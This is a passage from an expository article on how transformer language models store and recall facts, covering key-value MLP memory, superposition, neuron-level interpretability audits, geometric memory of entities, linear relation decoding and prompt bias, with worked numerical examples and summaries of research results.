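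That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The method also finds grammar, so it doesn't single out facts, but the same layers could easily store both. The Canadian example is another case of the reversal curse, which also affects facts learned in ordinary training. The toothache example is a better objection. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL produced "dentist" for both wordings, so it could reach the original association through keys other than the one the edit changed. This suggests that a fact is often more than a single entry in a table, though it is little help in deciding whether the association should be called "knowledge".

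### Why one neuron might serve many facts

Storage capacity is a strong reason to expect facts to share neurons. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron has 1,600 weights in its key and 1,600 in its value. That is enough for 320 facts at ten weights per fact, the rate worked out earlier for facts with a million possible answers. A model that used a separate neuron for each fact would waste nearly all of this capacity. But a neuron acting alone can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so to use the capacity well, the model has to represent each fact with a combination of neurons and use each neuron in many combinations.

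This kind of sharing can rely on *superposition*, which means representing several items as a sum of vectors in a space with fewer dimensions than items. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with two neurons that carry five concepts. We can space five concepts evenly around a circle and use each one's coordinates as the activations of the two neurons.

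| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1 | 0 |
| Opera | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Norway | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chess | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tax law | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's row. If only opera is present, opera scores 1 and no other concept scores above 0.31. Neuron 1 is active for all five concepts, so anyone studying it alone would see a meaningless mixture. The scheme works well only if concepts seldom occur together, because they interfere with each other. For example, if a passage about the tax affairs of an opera house activates both opera and tax law, the activations add up to (0.62, 0). The later layer would then mistake the topic for baseball, which scores 0.62, while opera and tax law score 0.19 each.

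Some neurons do look like this. Researchers found one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of text is called *polysemantic*. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but so would other things, including a shared feature that nobody has noticed.

### Athletes and their sports

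In 2023, a team of interpretability researchers tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it 1,500 athletes from a handful of sports, so they had hundreds of examples of the same answer, which is unusual for facts about people.

The route they found is much like the idealised one for Michael Jordan in the previous section. Early attention combines the tokens of a name at its last token. Five consecutive MLP layers then turn this combination into a hidden state from which a linear map can read the sport, and later attention carries the sport to the end of the prompt. The researchers could replace everything up to the point where the sport becomes readable with a much simpler model, which adds up vectors for the tokens in the name and passes the sum through the five MLP layers. This simpler model was right 86% of the time on a filtered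 set of athletes. In this case, the lookup is fairly local in layers and token positions.

The MLP layers are necessary because a sum of token scores can't represent arbitrary pairings. Suppose Owen Hale and Felix Marsh play basketball, while Owen Marsh and Felix Hale play baseball. If each name had a fixed score, positive for basketball and negative for baseball, the two basketball players' scores would have to total more than zero and the two baseball players' scores less than zero. But both pairs contain the same four names, so their totals are equal, and telling them apart requires something nonlinear that responds to the combination of names.

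The researchers tried to find out how the five layers do this, but say they mostly failed. They ruled out simple versions of the idea that each neuron independently recognises certain full names, because later layers build on what earlier ones computed. They didn't find a sequence of steps that a person could follow.

If the only way to know an athlete's sport is to have memorised it, no general rule leads from the name to the sport, so the stages in between may not correspond to anything with a name. Even an intermediate result such as "tall" would itself be a memorised fact. Other questions do have intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For that question, other researchers found small sets of neurons that represent the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

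A model might also remember one fact with the help of another, as people do with mnemonics, though nobody has shown that models do this. For example, someone might remember that the code "VA==" stands for "T" because the letters together spell VAT, the tax. If a model used coincidences like this, it would retrieve almost every fact by a different route, and no general description of the lookup would work.

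### Are neurons clean after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea that neurons are polysemantic. The new essay blames poor tools and fixable flaws in old image models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of *neuron poles* had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% had no explanation yet. (A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts each direction as a pole.)

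Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well think it arbitrary.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata concedes. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether to count those. Counting poles rather than neurons also makes a high score easier to reach, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, counts as two clean poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and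 doesn't much change the overall picture.

Some of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had explained in 2023. The blogger thezvi objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and the models and criteria do both differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat fairer comparison. When Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or looser standards.

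A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer tests. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results come from and calls for the same tests on unfamiliar material, such as gibberish and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

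The 2.9% figure is limited evidence that the model's facts survive, because words that depend on one particular fact make up a tiny part of ordinary text. A model could lose many obscure facts without its average error rising much. If obscure facts depend on weak contributions from many neurons, they are the ones that would be damaged. A better test would be to switch off the same activations and then measure the model's accuracy on factual questions, grouped by how often the facts occur in training text.

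### What a clean neuron implies about a fact

Even if the audit is right that nearly every neuron has one describable function, a fact need not have its own neuron. A neuron that promotes "Sweden" might help recall the birthplaces of Swedish authors, Volvo's home country and the location of Stockholm. An accurate description of that neuron would include nothing about Astrid Lindgren. The link to Lindgren would lie in whatever activates the neuron after her name, which could be its own key or dozens of neurons in earlier layers.

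A neuron for an entity has the opposite limitation, since the Titanic neuron, for example, presumably helps with many facts about the ship. A neuron would hold a single fact only if it responded to one particular combination of subject and relation, and none of the audits suggests that such neurons are common.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied facts by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the same word in both cases, although its inputs alone would make it look like a good case of superposition. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

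They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This goes against both the picture of four neurons per fact and the assumption that a distributed fact must be unreadable. A fact could consist of many contributions that each make sense, such as one for the name, one for the country and one for the type of answer.

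It is less clear how far this extends to arbitrary facts. Concepts such as "John" and "Sweden" recur across thousands of facts, so a model benefits from having neurons for them. The link between one obscure athlete and one sport is useful for almost nothing else. The five layers in Pythia may well end in interpretable neurons for basketball and baseball without there being any simple account of how an athlete's name activates the right one.

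### Taking facts out of the weights

If facts share weights with one another, they probably share them with grammar and general language skill too. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes *limited memory language models*, which are designed to separate facts from language skill during training rather than afterwards. An automatic annotator extracts facts about entities from the training text in the form (entity, relation) → value and puts them in a database. It also inserts a lookup into the text wherever such a fact occurs. In a sentence about Lindgren's birth, the text would contain a query with her name and the relation, followed by the value "Sweden" returned by the database.

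Training leaves the returned values out of the loss, so the model is trained to write the query but not to predict "Sweden" itself. When the finished model writes a query, the program looks up the answer and inserts it, and the model continues from there.

On standard benchmarks, models trained this way performed competitively with much larger ordinary models. This suggests that a model can become fluent without learning to produce every entity fact from its weights, and with little loss in performance. It's weaker evidence that the weights freed from storing facts were put to better use, because a small model with a reliable database has an obvious advantage on factual questions over a large model without one. The result also comes from models designed to keep facts separate from language, whereas ordinary training on the same text strongly encourages a model to mix the two in the same weights.

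In ordinary models, fact recall seems to be only partly separate from other abilities. Merullo and colleagues' edit to OLMo-2 damaged both recall and arithmetic, but largely spared the model's ability to find answers in a given text.

Even a limited memory model must store some facts in its weights. To write the query about Lindgren, it must have learned that she is a person and that the sentence needs her country of birth. It may also learn some of the values indirectly. If a later sentence calls her a Swedish author, and the annotator doesn't turn that into a lookup, the model is trained to predict "Swedish" in the ordinary way. Much of what people know, such as that a dentist treats toothache, doesn't fit into a table of entities and would stay in the weights along with the grammar.

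## Facts as the arrangement of entities in a learned space

Training adjusts the vectors for entities as well as the layers that process them, so the vectors could hold facts too, whereas in the key-value account they serve only as labels.

### A list of pairs or a map

A list of neighbouring pairs and a map can both record which towns are next to each other, but the map also shows that two towns are fairly close even if nobody recorded them as a pair. An associative memory is like the list, while a *geometric memory* is like the map and encodes entities' relations and attributes in their learned vectors themselves.

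Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, express the contrast in two formulas. If Φ(u) is the vector for entity u, the score a model gives to v after u is, in the simplest case,

associative: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the first formula, the vectors can be random because the matrix W stores the pairs. The second has no W, so two entities score highly together only if training has turned their vectors in similar directions. Turning the vectors also changes the scores of pairs that never occur together. Suppose three vectors of length 1 point at 0°, 30° and 60°. Each outer vector scores 0.87 with the middle one, and the two outer vectors score 0.5 with each other, although no training example linked them.

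### Finding paths in a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for geometric memory with a star-shaped graph, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on two kinds of example. In the first, which covered every link in both directions, the model received a node and had to produce a neighbour. In the second, which covered 75% of the paths, it received the node at the far end of a path and had to write out the path from the root. They tested it on the rest. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the model found unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy.

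The first step away from the root is the hard part. In a graph with 10,000 paths, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, whereas each later node has only one way onward. To choose the first step by looking up stored pairs, the model would have to trace the path back from its far end, link by link, without writing any of the links down. The researchers also trained models on the first step alone, so that the later steps could provide no hints, and these models still learned to choose correctly on unseen paths.

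It is hard to see how a model could learn this by storing a list of pairs. It would need to apply the same lookup up to ten times in a row, but training only scores the final answer, so a model that has learned half of the chain scores no better than one that has learned none of it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the learning time to grow exponentially with the length of the path. They describe this as an intuition rather than a proof, but their models did fail when they froze the node vectors at random values. Transformers also fail at the task when the prompt lists the links of a new graph each time, even if the graph is tiny.

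With a geometric memory, the problem takes one step. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to pick the neighbour of the root whose vector is most similar to that of the node at the far end. The trained vectors had this structure, with the first and last nodes of the same path more alike than those of different paths. The same structure appeared in Mamba, a language model design that does not use attention.

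### Why the geometry is puzzling

Models trained only on single links also grouped nodes by path, so the grouping does not require path-finding examples. These models could then learn to choose the first step with high accuracy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested and rejected three other explanations.

Lack of room for a list does not seem to explain why a model forms a map. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the number of associations an MLP can store grows in proportion to its number of weights. By this measure, one MLP layer in a model with vectors of about 400 numbers can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations, which is enough for the links in these graphs. In experiments on small graphs, networks that normally formed a map could also store the links as a list when their node vectors were frozen.

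Ease of training may not explain why a network forms a map instead of a list. On the small graphs, a wide network needed only two training steps to form a list and about 100 to form a map. The map is also not much more compact. A list takes up space for every link and a map for every node, and a star-shaped graph has almost equal numbers of both. The researchers calculate that the list is at most twice as complex as the map.

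Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler network, which has node vectors but no layers between input and output and so can't store the links as a list. Suppose a matrix A has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Then A² counts the two-step routes between nodes, and A³ the three-step routes. Repeated multiplication magnifies the matrix's strongest eigenvectors, so these describe the large-scale layout of the graph. When the researchers trained the simple network on single links, its vectors ended up mostly along a few directions closely related to these eigenvectors. Training on local links can therefore produce information about distant nodes. But because this network couldn't store a list, the experiment doesn't explain why larger models form a map when they could store a list instead. The maps in transformers were also less tidy,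 and the researchers suspect that these models mix the two kinds of memory.

They acknowledge that their results come from meaningless symbols in a few types of graph and may not carry over to natural language. They also consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts. Unlike ordinary knowledge, the graph has only one kind of link. Lindgren is linked to Sweden by birth and to children's books by profession, and a model that simply moved linked things closer together would treat Sweden as similar to children's books.

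### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a geometric memory that distinguishes between relations. Each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, one per relation, and a small MLP picks out the one for the relation in the question.

The following example has two relations, "was born in" and "died in", and four cities. Each city has a code of two numbers:

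- London: (1, 1)
- Paris: (1, −1)
- Rome: (−1, 1)
- Vienna: (−1, −1)

John Keats was born in London and died in Rome, and Marie Antoinette was born in Vienna and died in Paris. Their vectors contain the code for the city of birth, then the code for the city of death, and finally an empty slot:

- Keats: (1, 1, −1, 1, 0)
- Marie Antoinette: (−1, −1, 1, −1, 0)

Keats's vector is the sum of (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), for being born in London, and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), for dying in Rome. The relation vectors are nonzero only in the last slot, with (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for "was born in" and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) for "died in".

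For the prompt "Keats died in", attention adds the two vectors to get (1, 1, −1, 1, 2). The MLP then calculates a penalty *p* for each code, which is twice the difference between the last number and the number of the code's relation. The penalty is 2 for the birth code and 0 for the death code. The MLP applies it to each number *v* in the code:

output = max(0, v − p) − max(0, −v − p)

A penalty of 0 leaves *v* unchanged, and a penalty of 2 turns both 1 and −1 into 0. The birth code becomes (0, 0) and the death code stays at (−1, 1), which is the code for Rome. For "Keats was born in", the penalties are swapped, and the result is (1, 1), the code for London.

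This MLP contains no information about Keats. It performs the same calculation for Marie Antoinette as for Keats, and returns Paris as her place of death because her vector contains the code for Paris. To store the false claim that Keats died in Paris, one would change his vector, whereas in the key-value account one would change the MLP.

The paper proves that this scheme works for any number of subjects and relations. In its formal setting, every relation matches N subjects one-to-one with the same N possible answers. Codes made of 6 log₂ N random values of 1 or −1 can be different enough to tell all the answers apart. With R relations, a subject's vector therefore needs

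d = 6R log₂ N + 1

numbers, and the width of the MLP also only has to grow in proportion to R log N. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds just 96 numbers to each vector.

This makes the MLP smaller by moving the facts into the table of vectors, but it does not reduce the total storage needed. Each of the N subjects has its own vector, so the table contains about 6NR log₂ N numbers, which grows at the same rate as the minimum for any memory that stores NR facts. The total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup memory. The change could still make a model faster, because for each token the model reads only one row of the table but has to multiply by all the weights in an ordinary MLP.

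### What small models learn

The theorem shows that such a memory can exist, but training might produce something else. To find out, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with answers assigned at random. They compared models with learned subject vectors to models with subject vectors fixed at random values.

With 16 relations, the model achieved perfect recall with learned vectors of 128 numbers, but needed 512 when the vectors were fixed. The learned vectors are much shorter than the 1,153 numbers in the theorem, probably because their values aren't limited to 1 and −1. A rough calculation supports the idea that the facts had moved out of the MLP. The 65,536 facts take 12 bits each, or about 786,000 bits in total, and the smaller model's MLP has about 131,000 weights. To hold all the facts, the MLP would have to store six bits per weight,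 well above the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured in their small models.

The gap between learned and fixed vectors widens as the number of subjects increases. With eight relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects, the required length of learned vectors grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The required length of fixed vectors grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP's width stayed the same, and roughly with the square root of that number if the MLP widened along with the vectors. The fixed-vector results are what one would expect if the MLP had to store the facts, because its number of weights grows in proportion to the vector length when its width is constant, and in proportion to the square of the vector length when it widens too.

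The researchers also ran three tests on the models' internal vectors. In the first, they fitted a linear map for each relation from the subject vectors to the answer vectors, then tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The map was almost always right for models with enough capacity, but no better than chance on fixed vectors. Because the answers were random, the map could not have guessed them from a general pattern, so the subject vectors must have contained them in a shared format.

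In the second test, the researchers used these maps to find the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace the model's answer for one relation. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others.

In the third and most direct test, the researchers froze the trained model, invented a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them. The frozen MLP still answered a substantial share correctly. An MLP that stored particular pairs of subjects and answers would have scored at chance, and models trained with fixed vectors scored close to that.

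### Mistakes that reveal the type of memory

When the vectors are too short to hold everything, the two kinds of memory produce different errors. The table shows results for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. In a "wrong-relation" error, the answer is correct for the same subject but a different relation, such as giving Rome, where Keats died, as his place of birth.

| Subject vectors | Length | Correct answers (%) | Wrong-relation errors (% of all errors) | Median rank of the right answer when the model is wrong |
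|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6 | 78 | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13 | 81 | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59 | 84 | 3 |
| Fixed | 128 | 7 | 10 | 124 |
| Fixed | 256 | 55 | 39 | 7 |

In a geometric memory, the subject's vector encodes all 16 of the subject's answers, and the MLP has to suppress 15 of them. If the vector has too few dimensions, the answers overlap and the MLP can't separate them cleanly, so the wrong answer is usually another fact about the same subject. If errors were random, only 0.37% of them would be of this kind. With learned vectors of 48 dimensions, the models gave an average probability of 36% to the right answer and 34% to the subject's other 15 answers combined.

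An associative memory retrieves an answer with a key that combines the subject and the relation. Its errors come from other keys that happen to be similar, which can belong to any subject. Some will belong to the same subject, because the keys for "Keats was born in" and "Keats died in" both contain the vector for Keats. This may be why models with fixed vectors also made many more wrong-relation errors than chance would predict. The errors of the two memories therefore differ only in degree, and the difference shows up only in a large set of errors from models of similar accuracy.

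The researchers compare these errors to the way language models confuse capital cities. The comparison is loose, because a model that names Oslo as the capital of Sweden has the right relation but the wrong country. In their experiment, with learned vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, only about 3% of errors gave the answer for a similar subject, and about 3% gave an answer similar to the right one. The typical error would be closer to naming Sweden's currency when asked for its capital. The wording of the question helps ordinary language models avoid that error by indicating that the answer is a city, but all the relations in the experiment shared the same possible answers.

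### Evidence from pretrained models

The researchers looked for the same structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using facts about 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They trained linear probes to predict the output vector for the first token of the answer from the hidden states for the subject's name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, ½ when it ranks second, and so on.

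For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 with the initial token vectors and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the upper half of the model. Claude had compiled the facts, so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, the Wikidata collection used in LAMA, keeping only facts that each model appeared to have learned. The probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of these facts, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

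These results are weaker evidence than the tests on small models. Real facts are not random, so a probe can do well on a new person by using clues in the name. In Llama-3.1-8B, the T-REx probe correctly predicted the languages a person speaks 86% of the time, but the place of birth, which is harder to guess, only 35% of the time. The researchers also note that their causal evidence comes only from the controlled setting and that their evidence for pretrained models is correlational.

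How a model splits names into tokens also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 simple English sentences stating the same facts. A probe on the initial vectors was right 71% of the time when every word was a separate token, and a similar probe was right over 97% of the time when each name was a single token. Ordinary language models split most people's names into several tokens, so they have no single row in the table for everything about Astrid Lindgren and have to build a vector for her from the parts of her name.

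### Can both accounts be right?

The subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described may connect the two accounts. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the early MLP layers reduced the share of related words readable from the hidden state at the end of a name by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The enriched hidden state resembles the subject vectors in the geometric account because it holds many attributes at once, and later layers extract one.

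A deep model could therefore use both kinds of memory in turn. The lower MLP layers would look up the combination of tokens in a name and write out a vector containing many of the entity's attributes, and later layers would select from it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues count structured vectors in any layer as geometric memory, so this model would have geometric memory by their definition. But it would lose the saving in MLP weights, because the lower MLP layers would have to store the attributes of every entity. It is clearer to call the storage associative and the result of the lookup geometric. The two accounts then conflict only if one is taken to describe the whole process.

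More recent evidence supports part of this picture. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 correctly completed prompts in each of two models. To stop a model from processing a name beyond a given layer, they copied the name's hidden states at that layer into all later layers. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the answer stayed correct. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The models usually needed several layers to reach this point, and in about 80% of cases a different set of layers was also enough. Hochman and colleagues note that models may not use these alternative sets in normal operation.

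They interpret the early layer as the point where the attribute becomes available. But as in other patching experiments, the state may only identify the entity, and the model may look up the attribute later. The probe results give some reason to consider this, because in Llama-3.1-8B the probes worked best for people at layer 28, long after processing of the name could stop. Alternatively, the attribute may be present early in a form that a probe aimed at output words can't yet read.

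The final vector for an entity's name is also often not enough to produce the right answer. Hochman and colleagues supplied only this vector and took the states in all earlier layers from a different entity. Llama then answered correctly in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, later tokens may have relied on the name's states in earlier layers, but conflicting information from the other entity could also have caused the errors.

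The selection step may also work differently in large models. When attention extracted the answer in Geva and colleagues' experiments, it moved the right word to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state. This is compatible with the geometric account, because *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also proves a version of its theorem with one attention head per relation and no MLP. The account is harder to reconcile with the finding in *Summing Up the Facts* that MLP layers at the end of the prompt often raise the scores of many possible answers for a relation without favouring the right one. That looks more like adding a general expectation about the answer than selecting from the subject's vector.

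### Questions that combine several facts

A question such as "Who is the mother of the author of this book?" requires two facts in sequence. In a purely geometric memory, the book's vector would have to be long enough to contain the answer to every possible chain of relations. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 65,536 chains of four. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a model answering directly can avoid such long vectors only by having many more weights in its layers. One working design has a separate layer for each step, each containing a lookup table of all the facts.

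Chain of thought, in which a model writes down intermediate answers, removes this requirement. Once the model has written the author's name, it can look up the author's vector in its table and select the mother as it would for a simple question. A single layer is then enough for any number of steps, with vectors only slightly longer than for single facts. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, up to 16 relations and up to four steps, one-layer models with learned vectors were almost perfect when they wrote down the intermediate answers. When they did not, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

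Large models have similar trouble. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families and asked them to combine Wikidata facts that each model could state separately. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts, they answered every two-step question correctly. The failures aren't evidence for either kind of memory over the other, because a lookup memory also has difficulty if the second fact is stored in a lower layer than the one where the model finds the first.

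The contrast with the star-shaped graph, where models connected nodes up to ten links apart without writing out intermediate steps, probably comes from how the facts are structured. Each node in that graph lies on only one path, so its vector has to encode little more than a label for that path. People, books and cities belong to many overlapping chains, and no single label could summarise where they all lead.

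## Relational templates: what the wording of the question contributes

People who say that a model has learned a "template" for birthplaces may mean either a general operation that takes any person and returns that person's birthplace, or a set of default answers that the wording of the question makes likely whoever the person is.

### One map for every subject

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the general operation might be very simple. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at "Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. For each relation, the researchers looked for one matrix W and one vector b that could replace those layers for every subject:

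o ≈ W s + b

They calculated W and b from the model itself instead of training them. For each of eight example subjects, they computed the *Jacobian* J, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. (In one dimension, J would be the slope of a curve, and the approximation would be its tangent.) They then averaged over the examples:

W = average of Jᵢ

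b = average of (oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ)

This W underestimated how strongly o responds to changes in s, so they multiplied it by a constant, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense and grammar, on subjects for which GPT-J gave the right answer. For almost half of the relations, the linear map produced the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. It did badly on others. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. Most of the relations with the worst results had people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

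W and b are the same for every musician. If the map returns "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, the difference must come from s, the subject's hidden state. That state therefore already contains the fact, and the map only reads it out. The map worked poorly on the subject's initial token vector, as one would expect if early layers add the facts. This kind of relation map is a template that contains no individual facts, much like the small MLP that selects an answer in the geometric account.

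To check that the model uses the information the map extracts, the researchers inverted the map. For example, they calculated the change to the hidden state for Miles Davis that should switch the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", made that change and let the model continue. *Causality*, their term for the success rate of these edits, correlated strongly across relations (0.84) with how well the map imitated the model, and was usually the higher of the two.

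The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model gave the correct answer in 2% of cases, but the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first in 54%.

### Why some relations fit a linear map

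Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training text. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence, and compared the counts with how well the edits worked. In the OLMo models, the correlation between these counts and edit success across relations was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

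Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds were much the same early and late in training, so the number of encounters seems to matter more than the total amount of training. But a model can answer accurately without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, while edits through the map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

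These correlations compare relations that also differ in many other ways. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (October 2026) found that one can often predict how well the linear map will work without considering the relation. They gave the model neutral prompts such as "Russia is known for" and used a variant of the Jacobian lens to rank candidate words from the entity's hidden state. They then checked how highly this ranking placed the model's answer to an actual question, such as the name of Russia's capital. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear map.

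They propose that a linear map works when the answer is among the things most closely associated with the entity, which is usually true of a country's capital but not of the name of an actor's father. This fits the role of frequency, since things that often appear together are likely to be closely associated. In the same model, counts of how often subject and object occur together correlated more weakly with success, at 0.46, though Merullo and colleagues measured success differently.

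The result is less certain for other models. In six of them, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and a plain logit lens did better in Qwen3 8B. The researchers also adjusted the neutral prompt for four of these models. In Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66.

The table shows, for some of the relations, how often the linear map agreed with OLMo-3-7B and how many subjects share an answer on average.

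| Relation | Agreement with the model (%) | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 95 | 63.6 |
| Landmark's continent | 92 | 189.4 |
| Country's capital | 88 | 1.0 |
| Person's university | 59 | 1.3 |
| Star's constellation | 47 | 11.7 |
| Country's currency | 40 | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 7 | 1.0 |
| Company's chief executive | 5 | 1.0 |

Some of the high scores mean little, because a map could earn them by giving the same answer every time. Merullo and colleagues left out the continents of landmarks for this reason, since 74% of the answers are Antarctica. Universities have a similar problem because only the first token counts, and OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always produced "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time, which is exactly the score in the table. Two relations about years at first scored 100% because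 both the map and the model were predicting a blank space.

### What the constant adds

Rohweder and colleagues also tested the map's two parts, the term W s and the constant b, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo identified both cities correctly. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. When they kept its constant but replaced W s with the term from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none.

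The constant b is the same for every country so, apart from a final rescaling, it adds a fixed amount to each city's score whichever country the question is about. It can help Canberra beat Sydney only by favouring capitals in general. The other term has to supply the cities connected with Australia, and apparently it can do so even when it comes from a question about largest cities. The reverse swap worked less well, and the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The researchers had chosen the scaling factor after looking at an earlier version of the experiment on some of the same countries, and even the intact map failed for 10 of the 22. Still, where the map works, it seems to combine a part that depends on the entity with a part that favours a class of answers.

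Some wordings of a relation give a better linear map than others. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, instead of facts about entities. The fit varied between two models, and rewording the query affected it in different ways. The fit also doesn't measure accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B was poor at recognising subjective statements, but a linear map could still approximate its wrong answers.

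### Default answers

Just as a constant can favour capitals in general, a prompt's wording can favour particular capitals whatever the subject, a tendency called *prompt bias*. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) investigated how much of BERT-large's success on the LAMA benchmark came from this bias. A few common answers account for much of LAMA, so Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but an equal number of facts for every answer within a relation. A model that retrieves facts should spread its predictions much more evenly on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but BERT-large's predictions were hardly more even.

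| Average over relations (%) | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.03 | 7.78 |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five most common predictions | 57.93 | 52.18 |
| Facts BERT answered correctly | 30.36 | 16.47 |

The researchers then masked the subject as well as the object, so that BERT had to fill both gaps in a sentence like "… was born in …". In more than half of the relations, the probabilities BERT gave for the object correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subjects were present. The researchers describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the wording supplies the likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

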